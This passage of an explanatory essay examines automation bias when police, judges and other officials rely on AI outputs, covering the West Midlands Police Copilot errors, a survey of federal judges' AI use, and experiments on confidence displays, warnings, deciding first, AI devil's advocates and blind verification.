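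Cooke listed seven other inaccuracies in the written report. Most concerned disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. The table gives examples.

| Claim in the police report | What inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | No such match took place; an interviewee blamed a Copilot search |
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch police said 1,200, and said they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris |
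| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | Someone, apparently from a pro-Palestinian group, threw one Maccabi fan into a canal |
| Fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | Dutch reports recorded one assault on one driver |
| Several police officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing |

Some of these errors had nothing to do with AI. Guildford called the figure of 5,000 officers a "professional assumption", and the only officer who took notes in a video meeting with Dutch police threw them away after writing them up as an email. But the committee saw confidential evidence that some key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query.

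The invented match cannot have caused the ban, because the safety group decided to exclude the fans on 16 October, eight days before it received the written report. The police watchdog, the IOPC, said the report "underpinned" the decision, but the dates contradict this. The report may have helped keep the ban in place, since the group was supposed to consider the matter afresh on 24 October.

The false claims about Amsterdam may have had more influence. The officer in overall command included several in a letter to the group's chair on 10 October, six days before the decision, and the committee found that some of the questionable information in that letter came from an AI search. Police did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies when they briefed the group on 16 October, but Cooke thought the commanders would still have had them in mind when they made their recommendation.

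Cooke and the committee both blamed confirmation bias. The errors in the table about Amsterdam all make the disorder look worse or the fans more dangerous, whereas we would expect random mistakes to vary in direction. Officers who already saw the fans as the main threat had little reason to question information that agreed with them. A search worded around the fans' violence could also have produced one-sided answers. The officers' behaviour looks more like selective adherence than general deference to a machine, although we don't know how they would have treated a Copilot answer that cleared the fans.

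The match with West Ham is better evidence of automation bias. Anyone could have checked it against a public list of fixtures in a minute. According to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*, Guildford had earlier told MPs that an officer found nothing in the police's football intelligence systems and then "basically Googled" it. If so, whoever added the match accepted a machine's answer even though a search of a much better source had found nothing. But Guildford was wrong about the Google search, so the rest of his account may be unreliable too.

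Several people could have caught the error later. The force has a dedicated intelligence structure, but some of the material never passed through it, and the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report. The safety group did not want to second-guess the police. The elected police and crime commissioner told MPs he was satisfied with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence, but in the same session he quoted from a Dutch report that contradicted it. These people were trusting the police rather than Copilot, and most of them probably did not know that AI was involved.

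Guildford also treated the error as isolated after he learned that the match was fictitious. He told MPs that it was "one element in a document that was eight or nine pages long", The Jewish Chronicle reported. That is a natural response to a mistake in an ordinary report, but it is risky with generated text because the search that produced one fictitious fact may have produced others.

The IOPC is investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The allegations are unproven and may not lead to disciplinary proceedings.

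According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), the police inspectorate's final report recommends quality checks on intelligence work produced with AI. It also recommends that members of safety groups declare their use of AI and always have a person verify the output. West Midlands Police has barred AI from similar intelligence work. But the force had not authorised the original search, and staff who break the rules on AI are unlikely to declare their use of it.

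In June 2026 police in Derbyshire were investigating an officer who had allegedly used AI to create evidential material in several cases, according to Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026). If he did so deliberately, that would be fabrication, not automation bias. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) describes an inquiry, also in Derbyshire, into whether a senior detective used Copilot to make decisions in criminal cases. That would be much closer to automation bias, though how close depends on whether the detective also weighed the evidence himself.

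### Drafts in judges' chambers

Law clerks for federal judges in the United States research the law and often write the first draft of an opinion, so judges were reviewing other people's writing long before AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey on the use of AI in this work. In December 2025, the Northwestern University researchers emailed a random sample of 502 of the country's 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, and 112 replied.

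More than 60% of those judges had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. They preferred tools built for lawyers, such as the AI research features in the legal database Westlaw, to general chatbots. The table lists some of the ways they said they used AI themselves.

| Use of AI | Share of judges |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
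| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Editing orders, opinions and other documents filed in cases | 2.7% |
| Drafting documents filed in cases | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

The figure for drafting represents two judges out of 110. Even if those who replied were typical and candid, the true share could be from about 0.2% to 6%. Some may have been reluctant to report drafting with a chatbot, because the researchers sent the survey a few weeks after two federal judges had admitted that AI was behind faulty orders from their chambers.

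Some judges may not think of their tools as AI. Fifteen of those who answered "I don't use AI in my work" had already reported using a tool on the researchers' list, three of them weekly. They may have answered the survey carelessly, or they may regard an AI answer inside Westlaw as an ordinary search result. Judges who see it that way have no particular reason to check the answer for the mistakes that language models make.

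Judges reported more AI use by their staff than by themselves. About 40% said that others in their chambers used it for legal research. Jaitley and colleagues think this figure is more likely too low than too high, and several judges wrote that they did not know whether or how their staff used AI. A third of judges permitted AI in chambers, 20.4% prohibited it, 17.6% discouraged it without a formal ban and 24.1% had no official policy. Only 38.9% recalled court administrators offering them training.

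The survey shows how many judges could be exposed to automation bias, but not how many are affected, because it didn't test whether they would notice a wrong answer. One reply suggests that some chambers do check. A clerk who had finished a memo asked an AI tool to write one on the same question and found that 10 of the 11 cases it cited were fake. She was unusually well placed to notice because she had just done the research herself.

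The two faulty orders date from July 2025. In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals withdrew an opinion in a lawsuit by a drug company's shareholders after a lawyer pointed out that it contained invented quotations and misdescribed rulings. In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate replaced an order that had blocked a state law on diversity programmes in education. The original order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the law and cited statements from people who did not appear in the record.

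Both judges explained what had happened in letters to Senator Chuck Grassley that October. Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help write the draft. Both wrote that the drafts had gone out before their chambers' usual review.

On those accounts, the staff who used the tools trusted them too much, the usual check on staff work did not happen, and no judge carefully read the false passages and believed them. The orders are therefore weak evidence of how well a judge can spot AI errors when she tries. Lawyers in the cases found the mistakes because they knew the record and had a reason to read every line. A defendant without a lawyer might not have noticed them.

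Invented cases and quotations are also relatively easy to catch, because anyone with a legal database can look them up. Jaitley and colleagues note that specialist legal tools can reduce the risk of fake cases by drawing on real ones, but other mistakes, such as misdescribing what a court decided, are harder to eliminate. A misdescribed real case is more convincing than a fake one. Physicians in the skin disease experiment usually gave up a right answer when they thought a cited source supported the model's wrong one.

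Summaries add the risk of omission. Some judges who were early adopters of AI use it to summarise lengthy filings, according to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*. A judge who checks every sentence of a summary against the filing and finds no errors may still not notice that the summary left out the defendant's best argument. To find the omission, she has to read the filing for its arguments, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

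## Whether showing confidence scores and warnings helps

Confidence display, which means showing people an estimate of how likely each AI answer is to be correct, can help them decide which answers to check. A detective with ten face matches and time to check only three thoroughly would do best to pick the three most likely to be wrong. The estimates help her only if they are accurate and she has a better way of finding the truth when the confidence is low.

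### Why a score of 98 is not a 98% chance

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the machine is right, so that 80% of the answers marked "80% certain" are correct. A face-recognition similarity score can't be read this way, because it depends only on the two photographs being compared. The chance that a match is correct also depends on how many people are on file, how good the image being searched is, and whether the culprit is on file.

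In a made-up example, police have a sharp picture of a robber and search a database of 100,000 other people. There is an even chance that the robber is on file too. If he is, he has a 90% chance of scoring 98 or more, while each innocent person has a one-in-a-million chance. An average search then produces 0.45 correct high scorers (0.5 × 0.9) and 0.1 wrong ones (100,000 ÷ 1,000,000). Over many such searches, the share of high scorers who are the culprit is:

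*0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.1) = 82%*

Each later row of the table changes one feature of this search.

| Search | Share of candidates scoring 98 or more who are the culprit |
|---|---|
| As described above | 82% |
| 1 million other people on file | 31% |
| Blurred picture (the culprit reaches 98 half the time, and one innocent person in 100,000 does) | 20% |
| A 10% chance that the culprit is on file | 47% |
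| Culprit not on file | 0% |

A bigger database is more likely to contain the culprit, but that doesn't fully make up for the extra lookalikes. Even if a database of a million people were certain to include him, only 47% of high-scoring matches would be correct.

The software can't work out these percentages from the photographs. A police force could estimate them by reinvestigating a sample of past matches, and could print on each report that, say, seven in ten matches of this kind had proved correct. That would be far more useful to a detective than a score of 98. But it would still be an average, so an innocent man who looks exactly like the robber would get the same figure as the robber.

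### Experiments on confidence display

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) describes an early test of calibrated confidence scores, which match how often a model is right. Seventy-two online workers used census details, such as age and occupation, to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. After each prediction, they could keep their own answer or switch to a model's. Half the workers also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people.

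Workers who saw these figures switched to the model's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, while those who didn't see them switched about equally often at every confidence level. The display therefore led people to trust the model more when it deserved more trust, as its supporters hope, but their final answers were no more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was because the same cases were hard for both the workers and the model. When the model's confidence was high, the workers mostly agreed with it already. When it was low, their own predictions were even less accurate than the model's, so distrusting it did not help them. With only 36 people in each group, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a slight improvement.

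If this explanation is right, confidence figures should help a detective, who can look for an alibi, more than a face search operator, who has only the photographs. But giving the detective similarity scores would not help, because she would probably mistake them for probabilities.

Showing confidence scores has sometimes improved decisions. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites work by Tschandl and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed more accurately with an AI that gave confidence scores than with one that didn't. But in the paper's own study of people answering questions with AI help, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer.

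Higher accuracy doesn't always mean that people are catching more of the AI's mistakes. In an experiment described in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), people made more accurate decisions when AI models exaggerated their confidence. If the AI is usually better than the person, deferring to it more will raise the person's average accuracy, but the person will accept more of the AI's errors.

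### Language models that state their uncertainty

A generated answer can contain several claims, some much more reliable than others, so a single score may not tell the reader which to check. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three ways of showing a language model's uncertainty. In the study, 192 American adults with degrees but no medical jobs saw eight hard medical questions with the model's answers, half of which were wrong. They could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other three groups saw either a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or highlighting on the words the model was least certain about.

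None of the displays made people more accurate. They were right 66% of the time with no display and between 62% and 65% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the model more often (73% of the time, against 67% with no display), though a warning should make them agree less often.

People who saw the diagram searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% for those who saw no uncertainty information. The diagram group searched about twice as often when the model was wrong (34%) as when it was right (16%), while people without a display showed no significant difference. The abstract presents the overall drop in searching as a shift away from independent checking, which would be alarming in a detective, but these figures mean that much of the skipped checking was on correct answers. This is some evidence that displaying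 confidence can help people choose which answers to check, even though it didn't improve their own answers.

The better targeting may have failed to help because the researchers had chosen questions that a web search would not easily answer. A detective's checks can be much more conclusive, so it matters more that she aims them well and does not skip them. The scores were also the model's own estimates, which the researchers did not select for quality. When such estimates are too high, people rely on the model too much, according to the title of *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025).

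Explaining the uncertainty seems to add little. In an experiment with about 200 people, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that explanations of why an AI was uncertain changed neither people's confidence in their decisions nor how much they said they relied on the AI. Longer explanations may do harm. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study of 301 people by Steyvers and colleagues, in which longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A long explanation in a police report could have the same effect on a supervisor.

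According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), hedged wording such as "I'm not sure, but" made people less confident and less likely to accept an AI's answers, but no more accurate. In signal detection terms, it changed their criterion but not their sensitivity. Hedging could still be useful in a criminal case. If arresting an innocent person is much worse than losing a lead, police should want more evidence before they accept any match, even if they also reject some correct ones.

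### The warnings that Wisconsin requires

Wisconsin chose written warnings over case-by-case confidence figures. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant objected that his sentencing judge had seen a score from COMPAS, whose maker keeps its method secret. The state's Supreme Court ruled that judges may consider such scores, but only if the background report containing them includes a written warning (opinion on FindLaw).

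The warning must tell the judge that the method is secret and that the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals. It must also say that some studies have questioned whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk, that nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin's population, and that its makers did not develop it for sentencing. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. The court expected the warning to help judges decide how much weight to give the score.

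The warnings that State v. Loomis requires with risk scores seem unlikely to help, because they give a judge several reasons for doubt but don't indicate how far to discount the score, or for which defendants. The requirement that judges give independent reasons for a sentence is stricter, but a judge can come up with those reasons after the score has influenced her. Loomis's judge cited the risk tools at sentencing as one sign that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend", and later said he would have imposed the same sentence without them. That may be true, but nobody can check it, and the judge may not know either.

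One justice, who agreed with the result, wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record in each case. The same justice complained that the Wisconsin Supreme Court had asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers, and had refused a brief from the company that made it. Law professor Danielle Citron objected that people tend to rely on automated decisions even when they suspect a fault, according to EPIC's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016).

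Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the court's solution in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*. They showed 878 American former jurors the details of 50 past defendants and a machine's predictions, and asked whether to grant bail. The researchers knew which defendants had reoffended within two years.

The Wisconsin warnings changed people's estimates of the risk and how confident they were, but not their bail decisions, according to Max Planck Law's summary of the experiment. People also didn't get better at identifying the defendants who reoffended. Putting the warnings in plain language made essentially no difference, and neither did telling people that the predictions were not very accurate. When the researchers added strong graphical warnings, paid people for correct answers and told them how they had done, people followed the advice less, but they rejected it more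 when it was closer to the truth.

The warnings may have had no effect on bail decisions because people barely rely on the algorithm, which leaves little over-reliance to correct. In the same two researchers' 2019 experiment, people rarely changed their predictions after seeing an algorithm's advice. Small changes in estimated risk may also not change a yes-or-no decision. The experiment on warnings therefore shows that they did not improve lay people's decisions, but not whether they would help a judge who relies heavily on the score. It also tested bail decisions, whereas Wisconsin's warnings apply to sentencing.

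### Warnings about easily visible errors

Warnings have worked better where people could see the AI's mistakes for themselves. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked people to sort pictures of imaginary tissue samples by whether they contained more dark or more light cells. A simulated AI recommended an answer for each of 60 samples and was wrong about all ten samples of one kind. The table shows the share of those ten that people got wrong with the AI's help, and the final column shows the share for a group that worked without it.

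| Experiment | No warning | Warning | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 students, told that the AI was "20% wrong" | 29% | 13% | Not tested |
| The same experiment, told that it was "80% correct" | 29% | 20% | Not tested |
| 198 online participants, general warning | 30% | 17% | Not tested |
| 243 online participants, general warning | 35% | 32% | 4% |

The abstract reports that stressing the AI's errors worked better than stressing its accuracy, but the evidence for this is weak. Of the two informed groups, only the "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the uninformed group in the second half of the task, and the two informed groups did not differ significantly from each other. "20% wrong" is still the more sensible way to word a warning, because it is equally true and takes no extra effort.

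The general warning told people that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. It nearly halved errors in one experiment but did almost nothing in a close repeat. The repeat included people who worked without the AI, so over-reliance could be measured properly. Wrong advice raised the error rate by 31 percentage points among people who got no warning and by 28 points among those who were warned.

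Not knowing the AI's error rate doesn't seem to have been the main problem. Students who were told nothing about its accuracy guessed afterwards that it was wrong 22% of the time (the true figure was 17%), yet they followed it more than the others did. The same was true of Skitka's students on the flight simulator.

### "Lead only" labels and training

Like Wisconsin's limits on risk scores, the "investigative lead" label on a face match restricts what an official may do with the result but doesn't show how likely the match is to be wrong. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams despite such a label.

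Cases like his show that the label can fail, but not how often, because the times it works are rarely reported. A force could find out by printing the label on a random half of its match reports and comparing how many checks detectives make with and without it. It could also test a more specific instruction, such as "Find out where this person was at the time of the crime before you arrest him." I expect that to work better because it gives the detective a definite task.

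## Whether deciding first or arguing against the machine helps

Confidence scores and warnings give people information about the machine. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, contrasts such methods with ones that make people weigh the evidence themselves. For example, a reviewer may have to record a judgement before seeing the machine's answer, or write down why the answer could be wrong. Under forced disagreement, a colleague or a second system may present the case against the answer before anyone accepts it. Psychologists call such steps cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt quick, habitual thinking at the moment of decision. Medicine and aviation already used them, as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

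### Judging a defendant before or after the machine

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested whether deciding first protects people who judge defendants. In their first experiment, 150 Spanish adults read three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that all pointed towards innocence or all towards guilt. A supposed AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

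One group saw the AI's rating and confirmed or changed it, then gave their own judgement. The other group gave their own judgement before seeing the rating and confirming or changing it. People could choose high, medium or low, and only the answer that fitted the witness statements counted as correct.

| | AI's rating first (76 people) | Own judgement first (74 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: own judgement correct | 36.8% | 66.2% |
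| AI wrong: correct when confirming or changing its rating | 34.2% | 43.2% |
| AI right: own judgement correct in both cases | 63.2% | 35.1% |

The 66.2% in the top row is the accuracy of people who judged first, before they saw the AI's rating. The gap of 29 percentage points therefore measures how much wrong advice harmed the other group, and doesn't show whether deciding first protects people. After those who judged first saw the wrong rating, their accuracy fell to 43.2%, which was not significantly better than the other group's 34.2%. At least 17 of the 49 people who had been right gave up the right answer. The physicians in the skin disease experiment had also answered first, and they gave up a similar share of their right answers (17 of 48) when the model was wrong.

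Only 25 of the 150 participants ended up agreeing with the wrong rating when they could see it. Another 67 settled on "medium", so the wrong rating mainly made people unsure. This uncertainty can still do harm, because a medium probability of guilt may be enough to keep an innocent man under investigation.

In the second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers from several countries judged nine cases with clearer witness statements. The AI was wrong in three of the cases. This time participants rated the probability of guilt themselves, from 0 (low) to 100 (high). When the witnesses pointed to innocence, the average was 18 among people who had not seen the AI's wrong rating and 28 among those who had. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. Wrong advice moved people by about ten points even though the evidence was easy to read.

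Again, deciding first gave no lasting protection. With the AI's rating in front of them, 31.3% of the 128 people who had decided first got all three of these cases right, compared with 29.5% of the 132 who had seen the rating first.

An earlier experiment by Green and Chen, which Agudo and colleagues describe, is more encouraging. People predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. They were most accurate when they predicted both before and after seeing an algorithm's assessment. Deciding first may help a little in some tasks, but an agency can't assume that a reviewer who has written down the right answer will stick to it.

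The agency could make the first judgement final, but then it would lose the machine's help when the machine is right. That help was large in the first experiment, as the bottom row of the table shows, but the second experiment found no significant benefit. Agudo and colleagues suggest that the person should decide, the machine should give a second opinion, and a third party should resolve any disagreement. The first judgement would still count after the reviewer had seen the machine's answer, because changing it would bring in the third party.

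### Making people stop and think

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three forced-thinking designs, which make people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. People had to decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation at once, or worked without the AI. The 199 online participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictured meals and choose a replacement for it. A simulated AI was right about the ingredient in 75% of the meals. The table shows how participants did at finding the ingredient.

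| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 41 points when people just saw them and by 22 points when people had to stop and think. The three designs that made people stop and think did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first over a compulsory wait.

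With forced thinking, people did much better on the meals where the AI was wrong, but their overall accuracy was almost the same as without it. These averages imply that they did about five percentage points worse on the meals where the AI was right (67% with forced thinking against 72% without), presumably because they rejected some good suggestions. That could still be a reasonable tradeoff in a criminal investigation.

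Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, but the evidence for this is mixed. People found the forced-thinking designs significantly more complex, but did not like or trust them significantly less. People who liked and trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong, but that may only mean people who trust an AI tend to follow it. Dislike may be a smaller obstacle than the paper suggests, at least over 15 minutes, though a detective who has to use these designs every day might dislike them more.

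Later papers sometimes overstate what this experiment tested. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* describes it as showing the value of making people consider why an AI's suggestion might be wrong, but none of the three designs included that step.

The participants were also online workers with little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts four studies that found no automation bias, all of experts doing tasks in their own field, and suggests that much of the bias in other studies comes from participants who have no incentive to check. If so, forcing professionals to think would help them less, because they would already be thinking. But the radiologists and physicians in the medical experiments were also doing familiar tasks, and wrong advice misled many of them.

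### Making people answer for their decisions

Telling people they will have to justify a decision is an easier way to make them think. In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students on a simulated flight task made fewer omission and commission errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Shah and Bliss's *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (2017) describes a similar result with 52 students who identified targets in simulated combat. Students whose automated aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

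Mosier and colleagues found that making airline pilots accountable did not significantly improve their performance. This may be because professional pilots, unlike students in a laboratory, already expect to answer for their mistakes. Detectives and judges are more like the pilots in this respect, so an extra reminder that they are accountable may do little for them.

It also matters whom people answer to. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, cites a review by Lerner and Tetlock, which found that accountability usually helps most when people learn about it before they decide and don't know who their audience will be. Someone who knows what the boss wants to hear can simply say it. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, by Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, suggests that managers may expect the people they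 report to to value an algorithm's advice. Similarly, a detective whose inspector has championed face recognition may find it easier to defend an arrest that followed a match than a decision to ignore one.

Wilkins notes that researchers were present as authority figures in the earlier experiments, and nobody knows how long the effect of accountability lasts. A detective usually checks a match with no supervisor watching, and may not have to explain it until a year later, if the case goes to trial.

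### Counter-arguments from people and from AI

Committees have long appointed a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view, but this often works less well than real dissent. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) reports that people struggle to argue for things they don't believe, and *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) adds that the role can threaten a person's acceptance by the group. For example, a junior detective who has to challenge her sergeant's match every week has good reason to do it gently. A language model doesn't face this social risk, so several teams have tried using one as the devil's advocate.

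Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested this on predictions of reoffending. They put 350 people into 120 small groups to discuss real defendants' records and a deliberately flawed AI model's predictions. In some groups, a chatbot argued against the AI's prediction or the majority's view, either by asking a few questions at the start or by joining in throughout.

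Of the four chatbot versions tested, only the one that argued against the AI throughout the discussion made groups significantly more accurate, and that result was barely significant (p = 0.047). If none of the versions worked and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result this strong would still be about one in six. A safeguard against automation bias has to reduce how often groups follow the AI when it is wrong, and no version did so significantly.

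The chatbot that argued throughout also made discussions longer, and people in those groups gave the lowest ratings to their own performance and their teammates' contributions. Some participants stopped listening when a chatbot repeated itself or kept asking about facts not in the file.

Counter-arguments may work better when they are rare. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) studied members of the public answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 questions, participants decided alone, saw a simulated AI's answer, made a final choice, learned whether it was right, and then rated their trust in the AI. Doctors switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis 26% of the time when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower, even though they had always decided first.

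When trust was high, some participants also saw one or two reasons why the AI might be wrong. This reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% and raised accuracy by 8% to 20%. A forced ten-second pause also helped in the science task. Showing counter-arguments every time was less useful. When the AI was overconfident, people with high trust did worse with constant counter-arguments than with none. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people stop examining counter-arguments that always appear.

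Disagreement becomes a formality in this way, and police work would make the problem worse. If one approved face match in 50 is wrong, a system that argues against every match will be wrong 49 times out of 50. Detectives who notice this will ignore its objections, and those who don't will drop good leads. Timing the objections by how much people trust the AI, as in the experiment, would be difficult because the researchers could not reliably infer trust from behaviour and had to keep asking. The experiment also had only 20 doctors in each group, and they learned after every question whether the AI had been right, which detectives seldom find out.

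Another option is to have two AI systems argue opposite sides. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after reading either a debate between two AIs or advice from one. Among people with mainstream views on COVID-19, 8.6% of all judgements went from right to wrong after a debate, compared with 22.9% after advice from a single AI. As a share of the judgements that were right to begin with, those figures are about 13% and 36%. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) also report that debate helps people, but that weaker models don't correct their judgements in the same way. This is a reason not to let a weaker model judge the debate in the detective's place.

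The value of a debate between two language models about whether a face match is convincing depends on the facts available to them. Neither model can phone the suspect's employer to check whether he was at work.

A counter-argument can also persuade people when it is wrong. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), about a third of participants reversed their judgement on a moral dilemma after a language model argued the other side. Because these dilemmas have no agreed answer, the reversals measure persuasion rather than correction. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that a helpful track record made a language model more persuasive, but not human advisers. The persuasive advantage of true arguments over false ones was clearest when the arguments came from people. People could therefore come to trust a usually helpful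 AI critic too much, which would add a second source of automation bias.

### Where deciding first fits, and where it doesn't

Deciding first best suits the task of comparing two faces, because a supervisor can compare the photographs before learning what the software or the operator concluded. Forensic science has a formal version of this, called linear sequential unmasking. But the benefit may be modest. If supervisors behave like the volunteers in the Maryland face experiment, a binding first judgement would let through about 19 wrong matches in 100 instead of 25.

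Deciding first would take little time. At five minutes each, a first judgement on all of the NYPD's roughly 26,000 face recognition analyses a year would take about 2,200 hours, little more than one full-time job. But the department already skips many of its supervisors' reviews, and it could skip this step too.

When face recognition software picks a suspect from millions of people, the detective has no opinion about him before the search, so she has nothing to record. If she compares the faces without knowing about the match, it can't influence her, but the software has still picked him because he looks like the culprit. She may well make an honest first judgement that they are the same person and be wrong.

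An investigator can write down what she knows about the culprit before she sees a name, such as his height, build, apparent age and way of walking. This would have helped Trevis Williams, whose height should have ruled him out. The software compares only faces, so these other details are a separate test of the match. If she instead writes down the name of a favourite suspect, she may encourage selective adherence, because a match to that person will seem even stronger.

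An officer who uses software to draft reports could note the main events in his own words before he reads the draft. These notes would give him something to check the draft against and protect his memory from its mistakes. Writing them would take some of the time the software is supposed to save, so departments that buy it for speed may be reluctant.

Deciding first hardly applies when AI triages the messages on a phone, because an investigator can't judge messages she has never seen. Before she opens the flagged messages, she could list what she expects to find and then search the phone for anything missing. This can reveal messages she expected but the AI didn't flag, but not a message about a crime or an alibi that nobody suspected.

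A judge can read the file, decide on bail and only then open the risk score. This would work better for the Utah judges who worked alone from a computer file than in a court where the lawyers also have a printout of the score and may mention it in argument. Agudo and colleagues' results suggest that the judge should also have to record any change of mind, because the score could otherwise undo the benefit of deciding first.

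Courts more often require written reasons, as Wisconsin does for sentences that follow a risk score. But people can sincerely give reasons that had nothing to do with their decision. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Most did not notice the swap, and many explained why they had chosen that face. Something similar may explain why Ebbesen and Konecni's bail judges claimed to weigh many factors when they seemed mostly to follow the prosecutor.

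Written reasons are still useful because a higher court can check whether they are true and lawful, but they don't show what part the score played.

A rule that asks for reasons only when a judge departs from the score is worse, because it makes agreeing easier than disagreeing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels on data and were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. A court that wants independent judgement should ask for the same amount of writing whether or not the judge agrees with the score, and ask for it before she sees the score. No one seems to have tested such a rule on serving judges, though it would be easy to add to a trial like the one in Utah.

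## Whether independent verification helps

A second check is independent of the first if it is no more likely to fail on the cases where the first has already failed. How much it helps depends on this:

*share of wrong matches that get through = share the first check accepts × share of those that the second check accepts*

Suppose an operator and a supervisor would each accept 20% of wrong face matches when working alone. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% get past both (0.2 × 0.2). If the supervisor accepts 70% of the wrong matches that the operator accepted, 14% get past both (0.2 × 0.7), and the second check stops only 30% of the mistakes that reach it.

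A supervisor may repeat an operator's mistake because she knows what he decided. Police can prevent that with blind verification, in which the second reviewer does not know the machine's result or the first reviewer's conclusion. But two people can make the same mistake because they are looking at the same evidence. If an innocent man looks a lot like the robber in a blurred still, both may accept the match even if they work in separate rooms. To catch that error, someone has to look at evidence that doesn't depend on his face, such as his phone records.

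### A second person watching the same machine

In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone on a simulated flight task. The crews made omission and commission errors as often as the people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

Both crew members could see what the automation recommended, so this test was closer to a supervisor signing off a match with the operator's choice in front of her than to blind verification. People may also check less when they think somebody else is checking. In Dietlind Cymek's 2018 experiment on monitoring automation, people who shared the task with a partner checked less than people who did it alone. In New York, an operator, other operators, a supervisor and a detective may all review a face match, and each has some reason to assume that another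 has checked it properly.

### Blind and non-blind checks of fingerprints

Fingerprint laboratories have long had a second examiner verify identifications, so they offer the best evidence on whether blinding matters. In 2011 Bradford Ulery, Austin Hicklin and colleagues published a test in which 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints. Five examiners made six false identifications between them. Because several examiners had judged each pair separately, the researchers could work out that a blind second check would have caught all six false identifications and most of the cases in which an examiner wrongly ruled out a true match.

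This is encouraging, particularly since the researchers found the non-matching prints by searching a database of more than 58 million people. But six errors are too few to show how often two examiners in a row would mistake a very close lookalike for a match.

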